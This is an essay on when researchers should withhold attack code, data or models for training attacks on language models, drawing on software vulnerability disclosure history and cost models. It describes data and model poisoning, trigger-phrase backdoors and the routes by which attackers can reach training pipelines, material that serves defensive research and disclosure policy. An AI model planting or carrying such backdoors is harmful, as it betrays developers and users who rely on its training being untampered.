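# When researchers should withhold working attacks on model training pipelines

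## Training attacks, exploit code and the choices open to an author

A training attack changes the behaviour of a machine-learning model by tampering with the materials or steps used to produce it. Researchers study such attacks by carrying them out on their own models. A successful attack leaves them with both a finding to report and working materials that other people could run. Software security researchers have been in the same position for more than thirty years when they find a flaw in a program and write code to prove it. Their customs on what to publish, and when, are the nearest precedent for researchers who study training attacks.

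### How developers train a language model, and where outsiders can reach it

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large set of numbers (parameters) that a developer adjusts until the model predicts text well. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text in batches. After each batch, a program adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the model's prediction of the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A pretrained model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer fine-tunes it by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as requests with good answers to them. During fine-tuning, the model also learns to refuse harmful requests.

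The training pipeline covers everything from the collected data to the public hubs that host datasets and models, and many different parties contribute to it. For Claude Opus 5, a model from 2026, Anthropic used web pages collected by its own crawler, public and private datasets, and text written by other models. The company filtered this material before use. It also hires crowd workers through outside platforms to choose between answers and to test its models' safety. Smaller developers often skip pretraining and instead fine-tune a finished model downloaded from a public hub. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, counted more than 100,000 public datasets on one such hub, Hugging Face, whose four most popular models had passed 250 million downloads.

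Web text is the most exposed part of the training pipeline. The UK AI Security Institute notes in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* that almost anyone can put text online that may end up in a model's training data. Fine-tuning data is harder to reach, though an attacker could take a job with a contractor that supplies it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) consider this route possible in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, but add that researchers have studied its practicality much less. Attackers have the most control over models they upload for others to download, because they do the training themselves and can change the procedure as well as the data.

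Data poisoning is a training attack in which the attacker plants or alters training examples and the victim trains the model. Fendley and colleagues distinguish it from model poisoning, where the attacker trains the model and hands it over. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies both as supply chain attacks when the target is a generative model. It separately classifies attacks made through a finished model's input, such as instructions hidden in a web page that the model reads. These attacks leave the model unchanged, so they are not training attacks.

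Souly and colleagues pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that 250 planted documents were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish on cue. The number was the same even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, the planted documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Researchers had assumed for some years that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. The result removes that reason for thinking that size alone protects the leading commercial models. It does not show what an attacker could do to one of them, because the behaviour tested was crude and 13 billion parameters is small by comparison.

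A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when it receives a particular input, called the trigger. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a model a harmless backdoor. The model continues English text in English until a certain phrase appears, then switches to German. The team measured how often the phrase produced the switch, how often the model stayed in English without it, and how often it stayed in English after a similar-looking phrase. A backdoor that does well on all three measures is very hard to find by accident, because ordinary tests won't happen to contain the phrase. The same mechanism becomes dangerous when the hidden behaviour is to answer requests that the model should refuse, or to send out private data.

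### Vulnerabilities, exploit code and patches

The vocabulary of software security is older and more settled. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and exploit code is runnable code that uses it. The term "exploit code" covers everything from a proof of concept, often a short program that shows the flaw is real, to a finished tool that someone can use against a victim without understanding the flaw. The vendor (the company or project that maintains the software) responds with a patch, a change that removes the vulnerability. If there is no patch, users may have to rely on a mitigation, which makes an attack less likely or less harmful but doesn't remove the flaw. A common mitigation is to switch off the affected feature.

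A patch protects people only once they have installed it. The patch gap, the time between a fix's release and its installation, is dangerous because attackers can compare the old program with the new one and see what the vendor repaired. Willis (2025), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, pointed out an earlier delay. The maker of a chip or its driver may have a fix ready before the companies that build devices around the chip include it in their updates.

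Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor first and the public later, after a fix or an agreed deadline. The security community took most of a decade to reach this compromise.

### From full disclosure to deadlines

In the early 1990s many reports of flaws went to CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In a mailing-list post defending the centre, Vixie (1994) described the usual course of events. Attackers were already using a hole by the time somebody noticed and told CERT. CERT told the vendors, and some prepared a patch while others ignored the report. CERT then announced the hole and pointed to patches and workarounds, but gave no details.

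Many administrators and hackers wanted the details. In November 1993 Scott Chasin had founded Bugtraq, an open mailing list where anyone could publish a vulnerability whether or not the vendor had responded. It became a centre of what its supporters called full disclosure. As Goerzen and Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs*, tell the story, supporters argued that the underground already knew these methods and that system administrators could check their own machines only if they knew them too. Opponents thought that the list armed attackers, and some called the pressure it put on vendors a kind of extortion. Bugtraq had 2,500 subscribers in 1995 and more than 40,000 by early 2000. (It fell silent in 2021 and came back under new owners in August 2026.)

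Working code was part of that pressure. In March 1997 Jeremy Allison, a free-software developer, released pwdump, a program that let anyone with administrator access extract the scrambled passwords from a Windows NT machine. Most of the security community took it as proof of a flaw, but Microsoft denied there was one. Later a hacker group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, released Back Orifice, which let people with modest skill take over other people's Windows machines. Goerzen and Coleman partly credit such campaigns for Bill Gates's decision in 2002 to make security Microsoft's highest priority. Their history draws on interviews with hackers from that scene, who had reason to think well of the campaigns. It also does not separate the effect of the code from that of the bad publicity.

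CERT moved towards publication in October 2000. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced that the centre would make reported vulnerabilities public after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. It could publish sooner if attackers were already exploiting the flaw, and later if the fix required changing a technical standard. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, complained to Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", but conceded that CERT could hardly satisfy both camps.

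The 45-day rule still stands, and CERT/CC defends it in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The centre tells critics who want a shorter wait that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet. It also argues, against those who would keep unfixed flaws quiet, that secrecy does not last, because people who see no responsible channel for a discovery tend to publish it themselves, often with a working exploit.

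Project Zero, which Google launched in 2014, gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details, and that became the deadline most people in the field had in mind. From 2021 the team added 30 days for users to install the fix. Under this *90+30 policy*, if a vendor released a patch on day 47, Project Zero published the details on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90, it generally published them then. For a flaw already under attack, the deadline was seven days.

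These periods are now shrinking. On 13 November 2026 Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero will publish 90 days after its report, fixed or not, with few exceptions. The period drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The team is shortening the period gradually because vendors warned that a sudden cut would expose flaws they could not yet fix in time. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the company will replace its 90-day period with 30 days for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest. Both organisations give much the same reason, which is that a long wait made sense while a flaw was likely to stay private, but now that AI models are searching the same code, someone else may well find it before the deadline.

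Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about what should happen after a patch. Project Zero no longer holds back details for an extra 30 days, because Silvanovich thinks that attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, and that the delay gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic will still withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch is available, down from 45. An author who has described a training attack and is deciding whether to release the code must also judge how much secrecy still helps once part of the information is public.

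### What an author can release

A deadline sets when the details come out, but the author still has to decide how much to release. For a training attack, the options are roughly as follows, from least to most usable.

| Release | What readers receive | What an attacker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The bare finding | A statement that a certain kind of attack works, on what sort of model and with what result | Devise a method |
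| The method in words | An account of what the researchers did | Write the code, prepare the data and pay for trial runs |
| Attack code | Programs that carry out the steps | Adapt them to a target, run them and deliver the result |
| Poisoned data | The altered training examples | Get them into somebody's training set |
| An altered model | A model that already contains the backdoor | Get somebody to download and use it |
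| A ready-made tool | A package that automates the work for a target and behaviour of the user's choice | Choose a target and deliver the result |

A description-only release stops after the second row. The author publishes the finding and describes the method in words, but withholds code, poisoned data and altered models. The more detailed the description, the less this withholds, and a paper that lists every setting is close to being code.

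The middle rows of the table are only loosely ordered. Attack code is general, and a competent person can use it to produce new poisoned data for new purposes. A poisoned dataset or an altered model is tied to one behaviour, and defenders can learn to recognise exact copies of it, but passing it on takes no skill. In every row, the attacker still has to get the material into the target's training pipeline. Much exploit code for ordinary software reaches its victim over a network connection, whereas a program that generates poisoned data does not by itself put anything into a developer's web crawl or a contractor's next batch. Defenders also want these materials, since a team building a backdoor detector needs altered models to test it on.

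Authors can also delay a release, as OpenAI did in 2019 with the full version of its language model GPT-2, or release different parts at different times. In a trial that began in July 2025, Project Zero started naming the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, while withholding technical details and proof-of-concept code until the deadline. An author who is unsure has some reason to wait, because published code cannot be recalled.

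An author can also limit who receives the material. In a gated release, the author gives code or data only to people who apply and pass a check. CERT/CC has long done something similar before publication, sharing reports with vendors, trusted experts and operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk. AI companies also restrict access to whole models. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, available to everyone. Organisations working in those fields have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Gated release requires somebody to check applicants, and it fails if a recipient leaks the material.

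Reviewers cannot judge an academic paper unless it describes its method, so the description is usually public, or about to be, by the time an author decides whether to release the code. The remaining question is what the code would give attackers and defenders beyond that description.

Publishing the code saves attackers work, and may enable attacks by people who could run a program but could never have written it. Someone who can rebuild the attack from the paper in an afternoon, perhaps with an AI coding agent, gains very little. The code also gives defenders a quicker way to confirm the result, a common test for their detectors, and a demonstration that is harder for a developer to dismiss than a written description. Any harm or good that comes from the description alone happens either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If H is the expected harm, withholding the code is right when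 H(description and code) is greater than H(description alone). Both quantities can change after publication, as attackers get better at rebuilding the code and developers get better at catching the attack.

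## What decides whether a publication helps attackers or defenders

Attackers and defenders read the same papers, so a publication's effect on security depends on which side can do more with it. Programmers say "there is no security through obscurity", while a wartime slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". Peter Swire, a law professor and former privacy counsellor to the Clinton administration, tried to work out when each is right.

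*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) argues that secrecy works best when attackers get one try, learn little from it and cannot pass on what they learn. Its example is a pit covered with leaves, which may well catch the first trespasser but won't catch the next one if the first climbs out and tells people where it is. Mass-market software meets none of the three conditions, because a hacker can buy as many copies as necessary, ruin a few and post the results online. Training attacks fall somewhere between the pit and the software. Someone who plants text on the web may wait months for a developer to train a model on it, but can test the attack on a small model as often as money allows.

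In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) asked how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. A map of a minefield helps attackers a great deal and defenders hardly at all, so armies keep it secret. Advocates of open-source software assume that disclosing their code gives attackers little help, improves the design of defences and spreads those defences to other people. Swire thought secrecy was more useful than they admitted, because one or more of these assumptions often fails in practice. He was mostly thinking of defenders who hide facts about their own systems, whereas a researcher who withholds a training attack is hiding a way to harm other people's systems. The later version of the model covers both cases.

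In a talk covered in The Register's *Open and closed security are roughly equivalent*, the security engineer Ross Anderson argued that, under the standard assumptions of reliability modelling, opening a system to inspection helps attackers and defenders alike. If so, a general rule for or against openness can't settle a particular case, and an author has to look for whatever in that case favours one side.

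Publication can favour attackers partly because defenders usually have more to do. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race over a software flaw. Attackers find the flaw, build an exploit and use it, while defenders have to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. When both sides received the same new AI model at the same time, defenders were no better off and could be worse off. They gained when they received it first. The paper assumes that defenders have the longer route, and a panel of language models estimated each side's abilities, so the exact results deserve little weight. The general point also applies to attack code, because equal access doesn't help the side that needs a head start.

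### The factors on each side

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, broke Swire's two questions into a longer list for AI research. The list covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the ordinary benefits of open science, such as faster progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so a paper could do badly on it and still deserve publication.

A paper doesn't help attackers who would have obtained its contents anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this factor counterfactual possession. Some attackers could make the discovery themselves, and others would get it from them. If attackers share freely, one capable discoverer may be enough to supply the rest. Another research group might also publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard that possibility.

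Attackers must also be able to use what they read, and many ignore research or cannot follow it. A paper may contain everything an attack requires, or the reader may still need money, equipment and further expertise. Papers on training attacks usually leave the reader to work out at least how to deliver the attack. Research on defenses can also help attackers, because a detector's design shows them what to avoid.

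The same two tests apply to defenders. A paper adds little if they already know about the danger it describes, and more if the system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody had noticed this one. Defenders also have to turn the knowledge into protection, so Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people will work on a fix once the paper is out, whether an effective fix exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

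Their example of a bad case is a method that Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published in 2003 for deriving a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building. Locksmiths accused Blaze of irresponsibility. Publishing nuclear engineering research is worse still, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

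Software vulnerabilities are among the cases where publication most helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe describe patches as easy to write, often within weeks, and able to remove a flaw completely. Automatic updates then deliver them to users. This description is general and not based on measured patch times, but the contrast with locks is fair.

How easily a training attack can be fixed depends partly on how the model is distributed. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can replace the model for every user at once, which is easier than patching millions of laptops. But it needs a clean model to replace it with, and repairing a trained model is harder than correcting a line of code. If people have downloaded an altered model from a hub, each of them has to hear about the problem and replace their own copy.

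### The Goldilocks zone

A paper most helps attackers who are good enough to apply its result but not good enough to find it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. Very capable attackers gain little because they could have made the discovery themselves, and very incapable ones because they cannot use it.

The number of people who can use an attack they couldn't have discovered themselves depends on what the author releases. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, this group includes nearly everyone who can understand it. Releasing exploit code adds less skilled attackers who depend on other people's programs, known as script kiddies, because running a program takes much less skill than writing one.

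Dark Reading's *Disclosure Helps Bad Guys* gives a practitioner's account of the same effect. When a new attack technique appears, only a few people have the skill to profit from it, and script kiddies have to wait for tools. Once tools are released, total damage rises, but the early attackers make less money because they have more competition. A skilled criminal may therefore not want the code published.

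Each part of a publication helps different people. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a strong scientific insight matters most to capable attackers who had nearly found it themselves, while code matters most to less capable attackers, since capable ones can rebuild it from the paper. A trained model matters most to people who could not afford to train one.

Once a description of an attack has been published, releasing the code makes the attack possible only for people who could not write the code themselves. Three people who want to put a backdoor in somebody's model might differ in what they need. A researcher at a state laboratory could devise the attack unaided. A competent machine-learning engineer could not, but can write the code after reading the paper. A third person can install and run a program but cannot write one from a paper, so they need the released code. Releasing it may also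 save the engineer some weeks.

An attacker who has a published training attack still has to deliver it, so publishing one probably helps fewer unskilled attackers than publishing an exploit that works over a network. The exception is an attack that only requires uploading an altered model to a public hub, which almost anyone can do.

### What the GPT-2 debate borrowed from software security

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a year of argument about language models that could produce plausible fake text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The company feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it released a much smaller version and a technical paper, and withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure",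 an older name for coordinated disclosure.

A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles and also detects them. *Why We Released Grover* (Zellers, 2019) gives the team's reasons for sharing it. The largest version cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious propagandist could build a bigger one. Security researchers study attacks in order to stop them, and Grover could be used in the same way, since it detected its own articles with 92 to 97 per cent accuracy. The team published the code and the smaller models, and gave the largest to more than 30 research groups that applied for it. Zellers was unhappy with this arrangement because it took a lot of time and the team had made up the rules by itself.

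Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, also cited information security when publishing his team's model. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding the original was futile.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019), a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, estimated that another organisation would need about $100,000 and at least a couple of months to reproduce GPT-2. Withholding the model therefore gave people some time to prepare, but in the longer run it stopped only those without $100,000. Howard thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign government, which could afford to reproduce the model, while many of the people who might build defences could not. He was unsure what OpenAI should have done.

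Others, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to the analogy itself. EFF pointed out that fake news has no vendor who can fix it and that OpenAI had set no date for full release. It concluded that OpenAI should give academics the full model.

Shevlane and Dafoe agreed that the analogy was weak, but they drew nearly the opposite lesson, that publication does less for defenders when nobody can patch the problem. They cited criminals who had used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no update can fix. Telling the public to distrust what it hears or reads has a downside too, because people may also stop believing things that are true.

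They doubted that detectors would fill the gap. When the Grover team used its detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to catch, at least until the detector had trained on many of them. Attackers can filter their output the same way with any detector they can run. Even an accurate detector may be impractical, for example if catching a faked voice would mean monitoring everyone's calls.

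Shevlane and Dafoe also thought the critics had focused on the wrong attackers. A government may be able to rebuild a model from a paper, but an author should consider everyone who might misuse it, including the many with less money and talent. Defenders are often large technology companies that could have made the discovery themselves, so they gain less from reading about it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software vulnerabilities does.

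When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and conceded that it could not know of every threat. This is weak evidence about whether the release decision was right, because the smaller versions had been less useful to attackers and nobody can observe what an immediate full release would have done.

Only some of these arguments apply to training attacks. The one about voices and trust mostly does not, because a training attack exploits a technical process that developers control. EFF's concern that there is no vendor to notify often does not apply either, since a researcher who poisons a company's model can tell the company, although a method that works on every developer's models involves many vendors and has no single fix. The doubts about detectors do apply, because an attacker can test poisoned data against a public detector before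 planting it. The point about capable defenders also applies, at least to the largest AI companies. A small firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model has no comparable research team and stands to gain more from other people's work.

### Someone else will publish it

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that an author deciding whether to withhold code should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They would set aside the arguments that withholding it is pointless because another group will release something similar within months, or because earlier papers already contain most of it.

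Suppose five groups can each write the same attack code. If each expects the others to publish, all five publish, and each can truthfully say that its own release made no difference, even though a shared rule against publishing could have kept the code private.

The GPT-2 episode gives this some support. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and none had released a full-sized version. The company Hugging Face and the Grover team had also adopted staged releases. The two Brown students published their full-sized version soon afterwards, ending about six months of restraint.

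The main alternative to the rule is to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) gives a framework for measuring marginal risk, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the idea to models that anyone can download. Under this framework, a model that only repeats cheap and available capabilities adds very little risk.

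The best objection to Shevlane and Dafoe's rule is that an author controls only their own release. If working code for nearly the same attack is already public, withholding another version protects nobody and makes the new result harder to check. The rule also fits poorly with the rest of their framework. They accept that a publication does less harm if attackers would have discovered its contents independently, and it is hard to see why the same would not be true if those attackers would have downloaded the contents from a rival laboratory.

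The most likely reason for treating colleagues differently from attackers is that researchers can agree on a rule with one another but not with attackers. This justifies ignoring forecasts about colleagues who might still be persuaded to hold back, but not ignoring code they have already published. The argument is also weaker in a field where few people are trying to hold back. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a survey of papers on AI agents built to attack computer systems, found that half withheld their code but only 7 per cent gave security as the reason.

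Judging a publication only by the risk it adds to what is already public can hide how much risk has built up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to boiling a frog: each release adds slightly to the risk left by the last, and the total becomes unacceptable without any one step looking serious. It proposes deciding in advance how much risk is tolerable. Researchers who develop training attacks could do something similar by comparing their code with what was public when the line of research began, as well as with the most recent paper.

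A rule for the whole field can allow partial disclosure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes several levels. At one level, authors share sensitive material with vetted researchers who can repeat the work. At another, they publicly register what they are withholding and why, and release it when the risk has fallen. If most authors would accept such a rule, it becomes less likely that somebody will publish everything.

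### Weighing the code by itself

With the description already public, the comparison needs only the effects that code adds. The extra harm is roughly

N × a × h

where N is the number of attackers for whom the code is decisive, a is the time it saves each of them, and h is the harm each does per unit of time. For people who would otherwise never obtain a working attack, the time saved is the whole period during which the attack remains useful.

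The extra benefit is roughly

p × d × b

where p is the chance that a defence exists and that developers adopt it, d is the time the code saves defenders, and b is the harm the defence averts per unit of time.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 40 skilled attackers have rebuilt a training attack from a paper, and each does $10,000 of harm a month. A defence would stop them, so b is $400,000 a month. Another 20 people would attack on the same scale if they had the code. If it isn't published, they would have to wait three months for somebody to pass them a copy. Publishing the code would bring a defence forward by two months, but there is only a 50% chance that the defence works and developers adopt it.

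The extra harm is 20 × 3 × $10,000, or $600,000, and the extra benefit is 0.5 × 2 × $400,000, or $400,000, so the author should withhold the code. The table changes one or two of the invented numbers at a time.

| Case | Extra harm | Extra benefit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $600,000 | $400,000 | Withhold |
| Chance of an adopted defence rises to 0.9 | $600,000 | $720,000 | Publish |
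| Code is decisive for 10 attackers instead of 20 | $300,000 | $400,000 | Publish |
| AI coding agents cut both sides' time savings to a twelfth | $50,000 | about $33,000 | Withhold, though little depends on it |
| AI coding agents cut only the attackers' time saving to a twelfth | $50,000 | $400,000 | Publish |

The decision depends most on p, the probability that the defence works. Publishing becomes the better choice when p rises above 0.75. Software and trained models may differ most in this probability, so an author could be right to publish an attack on a flaw with a dependable patch but have to withhold one that plants a backdoor nobody can remove, even if every other number is the same. If p is zero, the code has no defensive value. The number of attackers matters almost as much and is harder to find out. If there are 27 or more, the author should withhold the code even if the defence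 is certain to work.

The fourth row is relevant to the argument that AI makes withholding pointless. If AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally, it reduces the harm and the benefit of publishing together, and publication still helps the same side more. AI can change which side that is only if it helps one side more than the other.

Gated release changes both N and d. Suppose checking applicants keeps the code from 16 of the 20 attackers and still saves defenders a month and a half. The extra harm then falls to $120,000 and the extra benefit to $300,000. On these numbers, gated release is better than either publishing or withholding. It gives defenders the head start that Landolt and colleagues found valuable, but this depends on recipients not sharing the code.

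The formula has two weaknesses. It counts harm and benefit separately, although an early defence would also cut short the attacks that the code made possible. More seriously, it includes the code's effect on when a defence arrives but not on whether one is built. Releasing the code may persuade a reluctant developer to build a defence, as the hackers who embarrassed Microsoft in the 1990s hoped.

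Suppose that publication raises p from 0.5 to 0.6, and that the defence would stay useful for a year after the date it would otherwise have arrived. The two months saved are now worth 0.6 × 2 × $400,000, or $480,000. The added chance of having a defence during the following year is worth 0.1 × 12 × $400,000, another $480,000. The total of $960,000 exceeds the original $600,000 of harm, so the author should publish. Slightly raising the chance that developers act can therefore matter as much as getting them to act much faster.

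## How disclosure changes the speed of patching

Disclosing a flaw can speed up a vendor's patch only if delay hurts the vendor. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) started from that idea in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* and measured how much sooner patches arrived once a flaw was public. Their estimate is the best available starting point for judging how much pressure publishing can put on a developer.

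### How a vendor chooses a date

A fast patch is expensive. The vendor has to take programmers off other work, test in a hurry and perhaps ship an emergency update. A slow patch leaves customers exposed for longer, but most of that loss falls on the customers. The vendor feels only a part of it, through lost sales, support calls and a worse reputation. In simple form, the vendor picks the day t that makes this sum smallest:

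C(t) + s × L(t)

C(t) is the cost of having a patch ready by day t, which falls as t grows. L(t) is what customers lose to attackers up to that day, and s is the share of that loss that the vendor bears.

Disclosure can give a vendor reason to patch sooner, as an example with made-up figures shows. Suppose a patch on day t costs the vendor $3.6 million divided by t, so a 60-day patch costs $60,000 and a 30-day patch costs $120,000. The few attackers who have found the flaw do $10,000 of damage a day while it is secret, and total damage rises to $40,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a tenth of the damage. Its total cost is therefore lowest if it patches on day 60 when the flaw stays secret, and on day 30 when the flaw is public from the start.

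If nobody discloses the flaw, each day of delay costs the vendor $1,000, and the cheapest day to patch is day 60. Immediate disclosure raises the daily cost to $4,000 and moves the cheapest day to day 30. With a disclosure deadline, the vendor can avoid the higher daily cost by patching before the deadline.

| When the flaw becomes public | Day of the patch | Customers' total loss |
|---|---|---|
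| Never | 60 | $600,000 |
| On day 45, unless patched | 45 | $450,000 |
| On day 30, unless patched | 30 | $300,000 |
| On day 20, unless patched | 30 | $600,000 |
| At once | 30 | $1,200,000 |

Immediate disclosure halves the wait for a patch but doubles the damage, so evidence that disclosure speeds up patching isn't enough to show that it protects anyone. The 30-day deadline produces a patch on the same date as immediate disclosure, with a quarter of the damage. A 20-day deadline is too short. Missing it and finishing on day 30 costs the vendor less than meeting it, so the attack is public for ten days before customers have a patch.

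Disclosure may also raise s, the vendor's share of the loss, because customers who read about a flaw know whom to blame. If s rose from a tenth to two-fifths, the vendor would patch on day 15 under immediate disclosure, and the total loss would fall to $600,000, the same as under secrecy.

*Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2007) models such grace periods. In the model, a coordinator like CERT sets the period to keep the total cost to society low, knowing that the vendor will respond in its own interest. The best period varies from flaw to flaw, depending on how dangerous the flaw is before and after disclosure, what attacks and patching cost users, and the vendor's own reasons to write a patch. The model also fits the recent cuts to grace periods by Project Zero and Anthropic, because a long period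 does little good once the damage before disclosure approaches the damage after it.

They also find that when several vendors share a flaw, the coordinator may be unable to find a period before disclosure that makes every vendor patch. When such a period exists, it lies between the periods that would suit the vendors separately, so some vendors get more time than they need and others get less. A researcher whose training attack works on many developers' models faces the same problem.

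### What Arora and colleagues measured

The team collected 420 vulnerabilities that CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that then ran Bugtraq, published between 2000 and 2003. Many affected more than one vendor, so the team tracked each vendor's response to each vulnerability separately. This gave 1,429 vulnerability-vendor pairs, an average of between three and four vendors per vulnerability.

They analysed the pairs with a hazard model, a method that medical statisticians use to study how long patients survive. The hazard here is the chance that a vendor releases a patch on a given day if it has not already done so. The model can include vendors that had not patched when the study ended, whereas computing an average patch time would require dropping them or guessing when they would patch. It can also count a single pair as undisclosed until the day the flaw became public and as disclosed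 from then on.

A 2010 study found that a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment after disclosure. A vendor with a constant 1 per cent chance of patching each day would take 100 days on average, while one with a 2.4 per cent chance would take about 42. Real vendors are less consistent, and the team estimated that instant disclosure brought patches 35 days earlier on average. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), by the same team, had put the increase at 137 per cent and the gain at almost 29 days. The multiplier was nearly the same in both versions, but the number of days was a fifth higher in the later one, so 35 is best treated as a rough figure.

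Open-source vendors released patches faster than closed-source vendors, and severe flaws were patched faster than minor ones. Vendors also patched faster when CERT was involved. The 2006 version gives two possible reasons, that CERT communicated better with vendors and that its analysis helped them fix the flaw. Alternatively, CERT may have tended to take on flaws that vendors would have patched quickly anyway. If either of the first two explanations is right, vendors patched faster partly because of who reported the flaw and how good the report was, and a researcher can arrange both without publishing anything.

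Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, applied the same kind of analysis to records from the US National Vulnerability Database, the government's computer emergency team and vendors' websites. Vendors were quicker to fix flaws that let attackers read or alter data than flaws that let them take a service down. Vendors also reacted faster under legislative pressure. Publicity is therefore one of several ways to press vendors to patch quickly, and a law can do so without revealing the flaw to attackers.

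Developers might respond faster to a training attack that makes a model leak private data than to one that makes it produce gibberish. This is a guess by analogy with software, and no study has tested it on AI developers.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

These flaws were not assigned to disclosure or secrecy at random, so estimates of how disclosure affects patching speed can be too high or too low. A coordinator may publish after hearing that a patch is nearly ready, which makes disclosure look more effective than it is because the two arrive together although neither caused the other. Researchers may also go public when they lose patience with a slow vendor. Disclosure then involves mostly the slowest vendors, and its effect looks too small. A hazard model can adjust for severity or type of vendor, but not easily for what a coordinator knew about the progress of a patch.

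Arora and colleagues checked their result against a second public dataset and found it consistent, but an outside reanalysis is less reassuring. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the software engineering data blog The Shape of Code, used figures the team had released for 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched longer than privately reported ones. The post suggests this is because researchers tended to report the most serious flaws privately, and vendors fix those first.

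The post then fitted a hazard model to account for severity and concluded that patches took 35 per cent longer under private disclosure, or 63 per cent in a later version. This conclusion appears to be reversed. In a hazard model, a ratio above one means that the patch comes sooner, and the post's ratio for private disclosure is about 1.35. The same output has ratios above one for open-source vendors and for severe flaws, both of which got faster patches in the original study. If the post describes its variables correctly, its model agrees with the raw data, and vendors responded faster to private reports.

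The post's coefficients also imply that, for a flaw of average severity, the ratio fell from about 2.8 in 2001 to 1.4 in 2002 and 0.7 in 2003, so public disclosure was the faster route by 2003. According to the post, the model fits poorly, and it is too rough to overturn the published finding. A database of published flaws also leaves out private reports that a vendor ignored and nobody ever made public, which makes private reporting look faster than it is. Still, these estimates make the direction of the effect less certain than the study's abstract suggests, and its size much less certain.

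The data are also old. In the same reanalysis, patches for publicly disclosed flaws arrived at nearly three times the rate in 2003 as in 2001, a change as large as the effect of disclosure. The usual order of disclosure and patching has since reversed. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) sampled 312 flaws in Java software from 735 reported after 2017, reconstructed their histories by hand, and found that most vendors released a fix before the public announcement. For these vendors, only the threat of disclosure could have sped up the patch.

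For researchers deciding whether to release a training attack, the most important limitation is that Arora and colleagues measured the effect of disclosing a flaw and did not estimate what exploit code adds. A description already discloses the flaw, so it should prompt whatever hurry disclosure causes. The estimate is therefore a reason to publish something, but it does not by itself support publishing code. It would do so only if developers ignored a description and responded to a working attack, as Microsoft's denial over pwdump suggests they sometimes do. Whether code speeds up defenders in general needs separate evidence.

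### Fix times under a deadline

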